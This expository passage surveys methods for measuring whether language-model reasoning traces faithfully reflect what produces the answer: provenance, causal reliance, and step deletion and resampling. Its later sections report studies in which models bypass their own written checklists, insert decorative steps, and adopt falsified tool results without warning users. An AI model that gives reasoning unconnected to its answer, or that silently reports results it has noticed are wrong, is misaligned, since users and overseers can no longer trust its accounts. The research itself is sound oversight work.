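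The share attributed to off-path steps depends on whether they are weighted by tokens or by dependence. In one test with Qwen3-30B on fact-chaining questions, these steps accounted for about 27% of the tokens but 55% of the dependence. When Liu and colleagues told the model to avoid reasoning that did not contribute to the answer, the off-path share of the dependence fell to 17%. They also deleted the off-path steps from finished traces and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that most of the deleted steps were unnecessary.

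The nearest published relative of an executed share comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, who trained a model to answer questions about images with tools such as a text reader and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, the model also names the supporting tool call, the evidence in that call's output, and whether the sentence quotes the evidence, condenses it or draws an inference from it. Part of the training reward is

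cited tool calls / all tool calls,

where a call counts as cited only if a record that names it passes a set of checks. The ratio penalizes calls that contribute nothing to the answer. Compared with a model trained on tool use alone, the full method reduced calls on the test set from 4,949 to 3,486 and raised accuracy from 70.9% to 78.2%.

Yu and colleagues' ratio covers only tool calls. The seating trace runs one program and uses its result, so it would score 1 out of 1 if the model cited that run. Adding 50 more steps of prose would not change the score. The ratio also cannot show whether the program computed its result or took it from the model's free text.

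The term "execution coverage" already has another meaning. Anantharangachar (2026), in *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, lists it among the measures for a system that turns mathematical problems into executable graphs. Those measures help find the stage where a run fails, whereas an executed share shows how much of a trace comes from programs and how much from a model.

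### Where a program's inputs came from

The executed share does not distinguish between the country count and the subtraction, because Python computed both. But the subtraction used numbers from the question, while the count used labels from the model's memory.

Database researchers call this kind of history provenance. For a tool call, it covers where the arguments came from and where the output went. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines a graph that records both, along with retrieved documents, stored memories and messages between agents. The survey distinguishes influence from support because a false memory, for example, can cause an agent to act without giving it a good reason. Similarly, an arrow from a label to the count in an executed dependency shows that Python used the label, but the label may still be wrong. None of the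 benchmarks cataloged in the survey tests the whole chain of provenance.

A list of inputs also leaves out how they combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proposed in *Provenance Semirings* to record this for databases as a polynomial, an approach now known as how-provenance. Multiplication means that the database used two records together, and addition means that either of two derivations would have been enough. For example, Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management* uses 2r² + rs for a result with three derivations, two that each use record r twice and one that uses r and s once each.

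For the seating trace, the reason that the count reaches three countries is

(Mumbai + Delhi) × (London + Dover) × (Baltimore + Washington),

where each name stands for the model's label for that city. Multiplied out, this gives eight derivations, each with one label per country. The dependency graph has six arrows into the count and suggests that all six labels matter equally. The polynomial shows that the United Kingdom would be on the list without the Dover label, because London is enough. So if the model had taken Dover to be the one in Delaware, the count would still have been 3 and the answer 18. The polynomial does not cover everything that could change the count, however. It gives the ways to reach three countries but no warning of a fourth, which the model would have added by placing Dover in France.

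*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) combines how-provenance with a language model. The model turns passages of text into short factual statements and the question into a database query. The database runs the query and returns the answer, along with a polynomial whose terms lead back to the exact words in the passages. In 311 of 400 test cases, a user could trace the answer back to the source text. The model had access to the expected answers while it built the statements and queries, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new questions.

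A record of this kind can be complete even when the computation is the wrong one. One question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the correct year, 1986, from two statements that the text supported, but it never established that the company had published the game. El Amrani and Galárraga could see the fault only by comparing the query with the question.

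### Why no path is fully executed

One could instead count whole paths from the question to the answer and find how many consist entirely of executed steps. In the seating trace, the question leads to the program text, and nine paths lead from there to the closing sentence. Six go through a label, the country count and the multiplication. Of the other three, one goes through the country count and the multiplication, one through the subtraction and the multiplication, and one through the multiplication alone.

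None of the nine paths is fully executed, because all of them start with program text that the model generated. Adding arrows from the question to the labels would not help, since the labels are generated too. The closing sentence is also a generated step on every path, but removing it would still leave no fully executed path. In Faithful CoT, the solver's output is the answer, and every path still begins with a program written by a model. The count of fully executed paths is zero whenever a model converts the question into the program, so it cannot distinguish good traces of this kind from bad ones.

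If an analyst left the program text and the closing sentence out of the paths, three of the nine would be fully executed, but only because the analyst had taken the translation for granted.

The last row of the earlier table shows how misleading a high executed share can be. A program that counted cities would need no labels, so its trace would have five steps, three of them executed, and five of its six dependencies would end in an executed step. Its shares, 60% of steps and 83% of dependencies, are far higher than the 27% and 61% for the trace that answers the question, but its answer of 36 is wrong. The mistranslation raises the shares because it removes the part of the problem that Python could not do. Translation fidelity therefore needs its own measurement, and an analyst combining scores should never use a high executed share in its place.

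### How reliably analysts can extract the graph

These counts assume that the analyst knows which step uses which. For executed steps, the analyst can read this from the program text and the log, which cover 11 of the 18 arrows in the seating trace. The other seven end in a label or the closing sentence, and someone has to judge whether each one belongs. A trace with more prose needs more of these judgments, which researchers usually leave to another language model.

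Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested how well models identify the premises of a step, defined as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it but would not be if any were removed. OpenAI's o1-preview produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 of them and disagreed with four, usually because o1-preview had listed too many premises. They then scored other models against the labels. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of the premises it proposed, 86% were correct on GSM8K but only 69% on MATH.

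Mukherjee and colleagues considered missing premises a more serious error than extra ones, since an extra premise does not stop anyone from verifying a step. For an executed share, extra arrows matter just as much, because they change the total. Extra arrows tend to be indirect dependencies. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models about one pair of steps at a time, the models often reported such dependencies as direct. On correct GSM8K solutions, this lowered the proportion of GPT-4o's proposed premises that were right from 89% to 75%. An analyst who drew every indirect dependency in the seating trace would have 33 arrows, 17 of them ending in an executed step, for a share of 52% instead of 61%.

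A prompt can partly guard against this. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses one that limits the model to direct dependencies, requires a confidence score for each, and excludes any below 0.3. The choice of threshold also affects the number of dependencies.

Newer models agree closely on which graphs to extract. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash extract graphs from the same MATH solutions. They compared each pair of graphs using F1, which is 1 when the two sets of arrows are identical and 0 when they have none in common. Average F1 ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. High agreement makes the counts repeatable, but the three models could make the same mistakes, and the study did not compare the graphs with human judgments.

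These solutions also followed a template with numbered steps. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-30B write freely and had another model divide the text into steps, the average unfaithfulness score on MATH was about 28%, compared with about 18% for the template. Qwen3-30B wrote new solutions for this test, so the method of dividing the text may explain only part of the difference.

Asking a model which text an answer came from is less reliable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) gave three older models a document, a question and an answer, and asked which sentences the answer came from. They then repeated the question with only those sentences as the source. The original answer came back in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The sentences a model names may be relevant but not enough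 to produce its answer.

An alternative is to alter a premise and see which later steps change. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) did this with GPT-4o on 50 artificial logic problems from the ProntoQA set, where the true dependencies are known. The method reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a method based on the consistency of repeated answers. All 33 dependencies it missed involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". An arrow found this way records an observed effect on a later step, rather than only a model's reading that one step appears to use another.

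## Which steps the answer causally relies on

An arrow in a dependency graph shows that a step uses an earlier result, but a different result might have led to the same answer. The Dover label in the seating trace is an example, since the London label is enough to keep the United Kingdom on the list. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define causes with graphs of this kind, where an arrow from X to Y likewise means only that changing X can change Y for some values of the other variables, possibly not the actual ones.

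The graph is more useful for ruling out reliance than for establishing it. If the graph has no missing arrows and no path leads from a step to the answer, changing that step cannot change the answer. If there is a path, the analyst has to test for reliance by changing the step's result.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if changing its result changes the answer when the steps it does not affect are left alone. A step is sufficient if it leads to the answer even after the analyst alters other steps.

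The country count is necessary, because Python multiplies it by 6 and only 3 gives 18. It is not sufficient, because the other number must also be 6. The Dover label is unnecessary as long as the London label is also "United Kingdom". If the London label changed to "United States", the Dover label would be enough to keep the count at 3.

A language model can give different answers on different runs, so researchers state both ideas as probabilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define the probability of necessity for a trace that reached the right answer. It is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if a corrupted step had replaced the original and the model had then rewritten everything after it. The probability of sufficiency applies to the whole trace, and is the chance that supplying it would turn a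 wrong answer into a right one. If the original trace always gives the right answer, the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient simplifies to

1 − P(right answer after the step is replaced).

To estimate this, a model writes several continuations from the replacement step, and another model scores each for correctness and coherence. If the continuations' scores average 0.3, the original step scores 0.7.

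In one version of the method, removing low-scoring steps cut GSM8K traces from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure used the correct answers as an input, so the rise in accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new questions. On AIME problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) applied the same kind of score to ten questions, and pruning raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88.

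These scores concern only right answers. A faithfulness grade has to cover wrong ones too, so it should track whatever answer the model originally gave.

### Rerunning the seating program

The test is exact for executed steps. The analyst replaces a value and runs the remaining lines in Python. Python is deterministic, so one rerun is enough.

| Change to the trace | Countries | Program's result |
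|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 18 |
| Country count set to 4 | 4 | 24 |
| London relabeled as United States | 3 | 18 |
| Dover relabeled as United States | 3 | 18 |
| London and Dover both relabeled as United States | 2 | 12 |
| London relabeled as Canada | 4 | 24 |

The labels are generated steps, but these results are also exact because Python computes the 18 from the labels. The model writes the closing sentence, so a rerun does not show what it would have told the user. The reruns also hold the other labels fixed, but the model wrote the Dover label after the London label. If it had placed London in Canada, it might have placed Dover elsewhere too.

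Changing either British label alone to "United States" leaves the result the same, but changing both alters it by removing a country from the list. Testing one label at a time with that substitute would therefore suggest that the result relied on neither, although it needs at least one of them.

Whether a label counts as necessary also depends on the value substituted for it. Relabeling London as Canada adds a fourth country, so the London label is necessary by that test. This mistake is plausible because there is a London in Ontario. A claim that the answer does or does not rely on a label is therefore incomplete unless it lists the values the analyst tried.

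### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern deal with joint necessity by counting changes. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the outcome, so a simple test would find that nobody's vote caused it. But if five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility as

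1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the vote. Each voter's responsibility is 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 for each winning vote in a 6–5 election. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

If "United States" is the only substitute allowed, the London label has a responsibility of 1/2 for the program's result of 18, because it takes one other change, relabeling Dover, to make the result depend on London. If "Canada" is also allowed, no other change is needed and London's responsibility rises to 1. With only "United States" allowed, the Baltimore and Washington labels have a responsibility of 0, because they already have that value and can't be changed to anything else. These zeros result from the restriction on substitutes and don't show that the labels are unimportant.

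In Chockler and Halpern's theory, whoever builds the model chooses which settings are allowed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) shows how this choice affects responsibility, using an example with two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3. The larger voter has a responsibility of 1 for the result. The smaller has a responsibility of 1/2, because that voter would decide the election if the larger one split 4–4. If the rules required each voter to cast all their votes the same way, the 3 votes could never change the result.

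The calculation also needs the right variables. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so a simple test again finds no cause. A causal model that includes only who threw makes Suzy and Billy equal causes, but adding whose rock hit gives Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. The same problem arises when a trace derives the same number twice. Deleting either derivation may leave the answer unchanged even though the language model used only one of them, and the text doesn't show which.

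### Deleting a step

To test whether the answer relies on a generated step, an analyst has to edit the trace and call the model again, because the step has no equation to rerun. The simplest edit is to delete the step.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used deletion to find dependencies between sentences. In their definition, a target sentence depends on an earlier one if

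M(question, all steps before the target) ≉ M(question, the same steps without the earlier one),

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next word, so random variation could not explain a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or less as a dependency and 8 or more as none, and they left out the cases in between.

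They then tested whether people could find these dependencies by reading the traces, which were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B's solutions to 15 grade-school math problems. Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which affected the target. It also showed what the target became without that sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

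In one example from the test, a problem says that James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence it depends on most is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would probably pick the earlier sentence that repeats the distance, but it had no effect, presumably because the question also gave the distance.

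The participants were therefore looking for the source of the information, while the test detected anything that changed the next sentence. If the model had mentioned the 60 meters one sentence later, the deletion would still have counted as a dependency. The low score shows that reading a trace is a poor way to find out what influenced the model's next step, but it doesn't show that readers misunderstand where the numbers come from. That limitation of reading matters for the seven arrows in the seating trace that an analyst cannot take from the program text and the log.

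Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted steps from correct traces by four reasoning models and called a step critical if deleting it made the final answer wrong. Only 80 of 8,507 steps were critical on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. The results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500 but had none on GSM8K, while Qwen3-30B had the highest rate in any test, 8.9% on GSM8K.

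These rates are low partly because deleting one step leaves all the later ones in place, and the later ones often contain the answer. In a related test with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, the last 5% of a trace was always enough to recover the correct answer.

Zhai and colleagues avoided this by also cutting off the end of each trace. They kept the first k steps, forced the model to answer, and found the smallest k that gave the correct answer, k*. The redundancy of a trace with N steps is

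1 − k*/N.

The average ranged from 61% to 93% across the four models and two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the median k* was 1, so at least half of the correct traces needed only their opening step. But k* cannot be lower than 1, so the measure does not distinguish cases where the opening step was useful from bypasses, where the model could answer the question with no trace at all.

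### Altering a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered steps instead of deleting them. They added small random amounts to the numbers in a step, cut the trace off there, and prompted the model with "The final result is". They then measured the probability of the answer the model had given after its full trace. This measure suits a study of faithfulness because it tracks the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

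Each step gets two measurements, one with the earlier steps intact and one with their numbers altered as well:

- Necessity: N = P(y | earlier steps, step) − P(y | earlier steps, altered step)
- Sufficiency: S = P(y | altered earlier steps, step) − P(y | altered earlier steps, altered step)

The True-Thinking Score averages their sizes:

½ (|N| + |S|).

The Dover label shows why both terms are useful. Suppose the altered value is "United States", London is the only earlier label altered, and the outcome is whether Python returns 18. Changing Dover has no effect while London is intact, so N is 0. Once London is relabeled, Python returns 18 if the Dover label is intact and 12 if it is not, so S is 1. The score is 1/2, which matches Dover's degree of responsibility. If the question listed a third British city, two other labels would have to change before changing Dover's affected the result,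 so Dover's responsibility would fall to 1/3, but its score would stay at 1/2 if both other labels were altered at once.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect on the answer "decorative". On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The scores were very uneven. For an older 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Decorative steps were mixed with influential ones throughout the traces. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks in which the model appeared to verify its work.

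The scores did identify steps the model could do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

However, a plan that matters a great deal because of the calculations it leads to will seem to have little effect if the model is forced to answer before writing them.

### Resampling a step

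Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue. They generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They then compared the final answers. If the replacement meant much the same as the original, the comparison would reveal little, so they used only replacements that an automatic similarity measure rated as different. The counterfactual importance of a sentence is

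KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are identical. Suppose that with the original sentence, the model answers 18 in 90% of continuations and 12 in the rest, but a different sentence makes the two answers equally likely. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

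Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in their main experiment. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had more counterfactual importance than those that calculated or recalled facts. Calculations were the largest category, at 32.7% of sentences, while plans made up 15.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

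Bogdan and colleagues also forced early answers on the same traces, and by this method calculations were the most influential steps. The two methods disagree because they measure different things. A calculation can supply a number that the answer needs, even though its result is largely settled once the calculation has been chosen.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each 6, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence when the model could continue reasoning, but when it was forced to answer immediately, it was still wrong.

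The evidence comes from ten problems, chosen because the model's answers to them varied. On an easier problem, a different plan might lead to the same answer. The estimates are also noisy for sentences that the model nearly always writes the same way, because few replacements differ enough to use. The London label would probably be one of these, since a capable model would write "United Kingdom" almost every time.

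### Recovery and redundancy

A model that continues after an edit can also correct the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models with problems that all of them could solve. They edited traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. The edits included a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, a string of random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, the majority of continuations still reached the correct answer, although early edits did more damage.

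The models often recovered by expressing doubt, in phrases such as "let me check". Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the trace. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model ignored the altered step, because the model may have detected the error and worked around it.

A changed answer can also mislead. One of the edits paraphrased the trace up to that point, keeping its content but tending to remove expressions of doubt, and this lowered accuracy. Because a step's wording can affect the answer separately from its result, an analyst should compare each altered step with a paraphrase that keeps the result the same. If a step has a fixed format and the answer that should follow from the altered step can be computed, the analyst can also check that the answer changes to that value.

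Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, made this kind of comparison by changing one step at a time in four ways: deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing the model's internal activity for that step with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model answered correctly. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. They had excluded questions that the models could usually answer without a trace, so a bypass is a less likely explanation here than in Zhai and colleagues' results.

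Because single changes revealed so little, Nikankin and colleagues looked for sets of steps. For any selection of steps T from a trace, they gave the model only the question and T, asked for an answer five times, and defined

Sufficiency(T) = correct answers / 5.

They then discarded everything after the point where the trace was already sufficient, and kept removing steps as long as sufficiency stayed at 0.8 or higher and the remaining text was still something the model might plausibly write. The plausibility condition rules out a "trace" that simply states the answer. When the search used signals from inside the model to choose the order of removal, it kept 18% to 31% of the steps left after the initial cut, depending on the model and dataset.

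Removing any single step from such a set would violate one of the conditions, so each step is necessary within the set. It may not be necessary in the original trace, where other steps could replace it. In the seating trace, for example, any of the eight combinations with one label per country would be enough for a count of 3.

Reading the trace was of limited help, as it was for Levy and colleagues' participants. For all five models on both datasets, the final sets of steps were larger when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the steps and chose which to remove than when the order of removal was random.

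### Unlearning a step

Redundancy and recovery affect every method that edits text. Later steps left in place may still contain what the deleted step contributed, and a model that rewrites them may make up for the deletion. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of the text.

Their method starts with the question and the steps before the one under test. The model answers directly from this partial trace, and the method records that answer. It then retrains a copy of the model so that the copy becomes less likely to write the tested step at that point. This is called unlearning, and an additional term in the training keeps the copy's other predictions close to the original's. Interventional step credit is the resulting change in confidence:

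credit = |L(original model) − L(altered model)|,

where L is the average log-probability that each model assigns to the tokens of the recorded answer. Both models see the same partial trace, and neither writes any further steps.

Li, Bai and colleagues compared step credit with two other ways of scoring steps, one based on the model's attention and the other on its uncertainty. They removed low-scoring steps from 50 correct traces by a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed higher when they chose the steps by step credit, especially when they removed many. Unlearning a high-credit step also changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning a low-credit one. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Training with these scores shortened responses by up to 62% on average, with no loss of average accuracy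 in mathematics.

The credit measures reliance on the written trace less directly. The tested step is absent from the text when the two models' confidence is measured, so the score indicates whether the ability to produce the step also supports the answer, but not whether the model would have used the step after writing it. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a separate round of retraining for each step. In the seating trace, it could apply to the program text or a label but not to the country count, because Python computes the count and there is nothing in the model to unlearn.

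### Influence and the executed share

Resampling and replacement give opposite results for executed steps. Python returns 6 for 8 − 2 every time, so resampling the subtraction never produces a different value to compare, and the step has no measurable influence by this method. But if the analyst replaces the 6 with a 5, the program returns 15, so the result relies completely on the subtraction. The methods disagree because resampling tests whether the trace could have gone differently at that point, while replacement tests whether the value affected the result.

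If plans have the most influence on which answer a model reaches, and an interpreter executes only the calculations, a high executed share can overstate how faithful a trace is. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. In the seating trace, 11 of the 18 dependencies are executed, but the model decided to count countries rather than cities. That decision is part of a single step, the program text, and the trace does not show how the model made it.

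The evidence for the premise is mixed. Bogdan and colleagues' results support it, and Zhao and colleagues found that most decorative steps were calculations, though calculations may be the most common kind of step. But calculations rank first under forced answering, and Nikankin and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted the steps in their minimal sets by function. All of these traces were text only, with the model doing its own arithmetic. A direct test would be to have a model write the seating program a hundred times and record what each version counted.

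## Whether the model hands over its steps and uses the result

The seating trace switches between generated and executed steps twice. The model passes its program and six labels to Python, and Python returns 18, which the model puts into a sentence. Python's guarantee covers only the execution between those two points. The model could write "Dover: United Kingdom" in its text and then enter a different country in the program, or receive 18 and report a different number.

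An analyst can test whether the model hands over its steps by changing a step it has written and checking whether the tool receives the change. To test whether the model uses the result, the analyst changes the tool's output and checks whether the answer reflects the change.

### Editing a checklist before the model decides

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a fixed structure, such as a checklist, before giving a decision. These structures are appealing partly because a doctor or teacher can correct an entry and expect the decision to change accordingly. Somov and colleagues chose four datasets in which a deterministic function computes the decision from the structure, so every edit has exactly one correct outcome, which is rarely true of edits to free text.

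The model first writes a structure m and a decision y. If the structure is correct, the researchers introduce an error that changes the decision it implies. If it is wrong, they replace it with the correct one. They then give the model the same question again, with the edited structure m′ already filled in as the start of its reply, and the model completes the reply with a new decision y′. Two measures compare these decisions with C(m), the decision that the function computes from a structure:

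F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(m′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of cases. F_ID is the rate of agreement before an edit, and F_Strong is the rate of agreement both before and after. Because of bypasses, a high F_ID does not show that a model uses its structure.

In one example, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking eight items true or false. It marks seven as true and gives a grade of 7. When the researchers change one of the seven to false, the model gives a 6, so the case counts toward both measures. If the model had still given a 7, the case would have counted only toward F_ID.

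The experiment covered 12 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives averages of the 12 models' scores.

| Dataset and task | Structure | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | True-or-false checklist | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
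| TabFact: check a statement against a table | Formal query | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval: predict what a Python function returns | Values of the variables, line by line | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Somov and colleagues report an average drop of 18 to 23 points on three of the datasets. That range fits the 11 smaller models, and including Qwen3-235B raises the upper end to 24.

Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, from 0.74 to 0.16 on the code traces. A simple function from the paper, which adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y, and returns twice y, shows how this can happen. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4 and the function returns 8. If the researchers change y to 7, the trace implies 14, but a model that can read the function can still work out 8. Larger Qwen models are better at this, and their drop on code traces grew unevenly, from 13 points at 1.7 billion parameters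 to 42 at 32 billion and 58 at 235 billion.

On chemistry grading, larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The models could not easily bypass the checklist, since they gave the right grade only 27% of the time without one, and the larger models were probably better at counting its items. The gap therefore seems to have at least two causes. Some models fail to compute what the structure implies, and others compute the answer in another way.

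The gap alone is a poor score, since Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on TabFact because its decisions never agreed with its structures even before the edit. For the same reason, the small average gap on TabFact does not show that the models relied on their queries much more than on their checklists. Of the cases that agreed before the edit, about 75% on TabFact and 72% on RiceChem still agreed afterwards.

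The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is discouraging for the doctor who wants to fix a checklist. But the comparison is not quite even, because the corrections apply only to cases where the model got the structure wrong, and those cases may be harder.

Instructing Qwen-3 8B more strongly, by telling it to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer replies that followed an edit over replies that ignored it worked better on chemistry grading, where F_Strong reached 0.73. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong fell slightly to 0.29. A model can therefore become more accurate and agree more often with its own checklist without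 relying on it more.

### What a tool changes

In a second experiment, Somov and colleagues moved the function C into a tool. The model still wrote the structure, but then had to pass it to the tool, whose output became the decision. In chemistry grading, for example, the model passed a list of true and false values and the tool counted the true ones. The gap fell below 0.03 in most configurations across eight models and the four datasets.

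The size of the improvement is uncertain for some models. The paper's discussion of the tool gives fact-checking gaps without it of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the scores in the main results give 0.41 and 0.17. With the tool, no model's gap on that dataset exceeded 0.03.

With the tool, the model does not have to count anything and has no opportunity to write a decision of its own. It only has to copy a list from a few lines above. Because the tool removes both the difficulty of computing and the opportunity for a bypass, the smaller gap does not show which one caused the original failures. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, but they attribute the failures on code traces to active bypass.

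The experiment provides some evidence about the handover. Because the original question was still in the prompt, the model could have passed its own earlier list, or one chosen to produce a particular verdict, but it seldom did. Two small models had trouble even with copying, and on chemistry grading the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The experiment does not show that a model would rely on the structure if it made the decision itself, because the reliance comes from the design, as it does in Faithful CoT.

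Removing the original question would help separate the two causes. For the seating question, an analyst could give the model the list India, India, Canada, United Kingdom, United States, United States, without the cities, and ask for six times the number of different countries. If the model answers 24, but answers 18 again when given the same list with the original question, it can do the calculation and is bypassing the list.

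Accuracy did not generally improve along with measured faithfulness. Average accuracy with the tool fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on code traces, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking, and barely changed on chemistry grading. A likely reason is that the tool works from the structure the model wrote, including any mistakes in it, whereas a model that bypasses a faulty trace can still answer correctly. Badly formed tool calls may also have contributed.

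### Replacing 18 with 22

In most systems the model writes something after the tool returns, as it does in the seating trace. Suppose an analyst changes Python's result from 18 to 22 before the model sees it. If the closing sentence gives 22 seats, the answer relied on the result. If it gives 18, the model may have ignored the result, or it may have detected the error, as models sometimes do with altered steps in free text. It would have good reason to reject 22, because the program multiplies a whole number by 6, and 22 is not a multiple of 6. A false result of 24 would be harder to catch, since the program would return 24 if there were four countries.

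Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a similar test. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code. After each run, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and they reversed the sign in half of the problems. The models gave the false result as their answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was still 33.5% on problems that the model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts, so inability to do the arithmetic does not explain the result. On those problems, the models adopted about half of the false results when the sign stayed the same, as when 18 became 22.

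The rate varied widely between models. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%, although both solved about 93% of the problems without the tool. An analyst therefore has to test the model that wrote the trace and cannot assume a typical level of reliance.

Models often adopted a false result after noticing that something was wrong. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the tests with code and web search, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false information included a warning to the user. A trace can therefore contain the correct value, 18, as a generated step and still end with 22 because the model followed the tool.

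How the model receives the number also matters. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The model's access to a tool also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the number may not fully explain the gap. An analyst still needs to replace the result inside a real call, because pasting "Python returned 22" into a prompt could lead them to badly underestimate reliance.

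### Correct results that the model ignores

The opposite failure also occurs. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained to combine mathematical reasoning with Python. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. Python returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

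Xu, Ji and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the tested model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in more than half of all conflicts the tested model went with its own reasoning. Ignoring a correct tool result accounted for at least 15% of errors for each of the four models on each of the four datasets.

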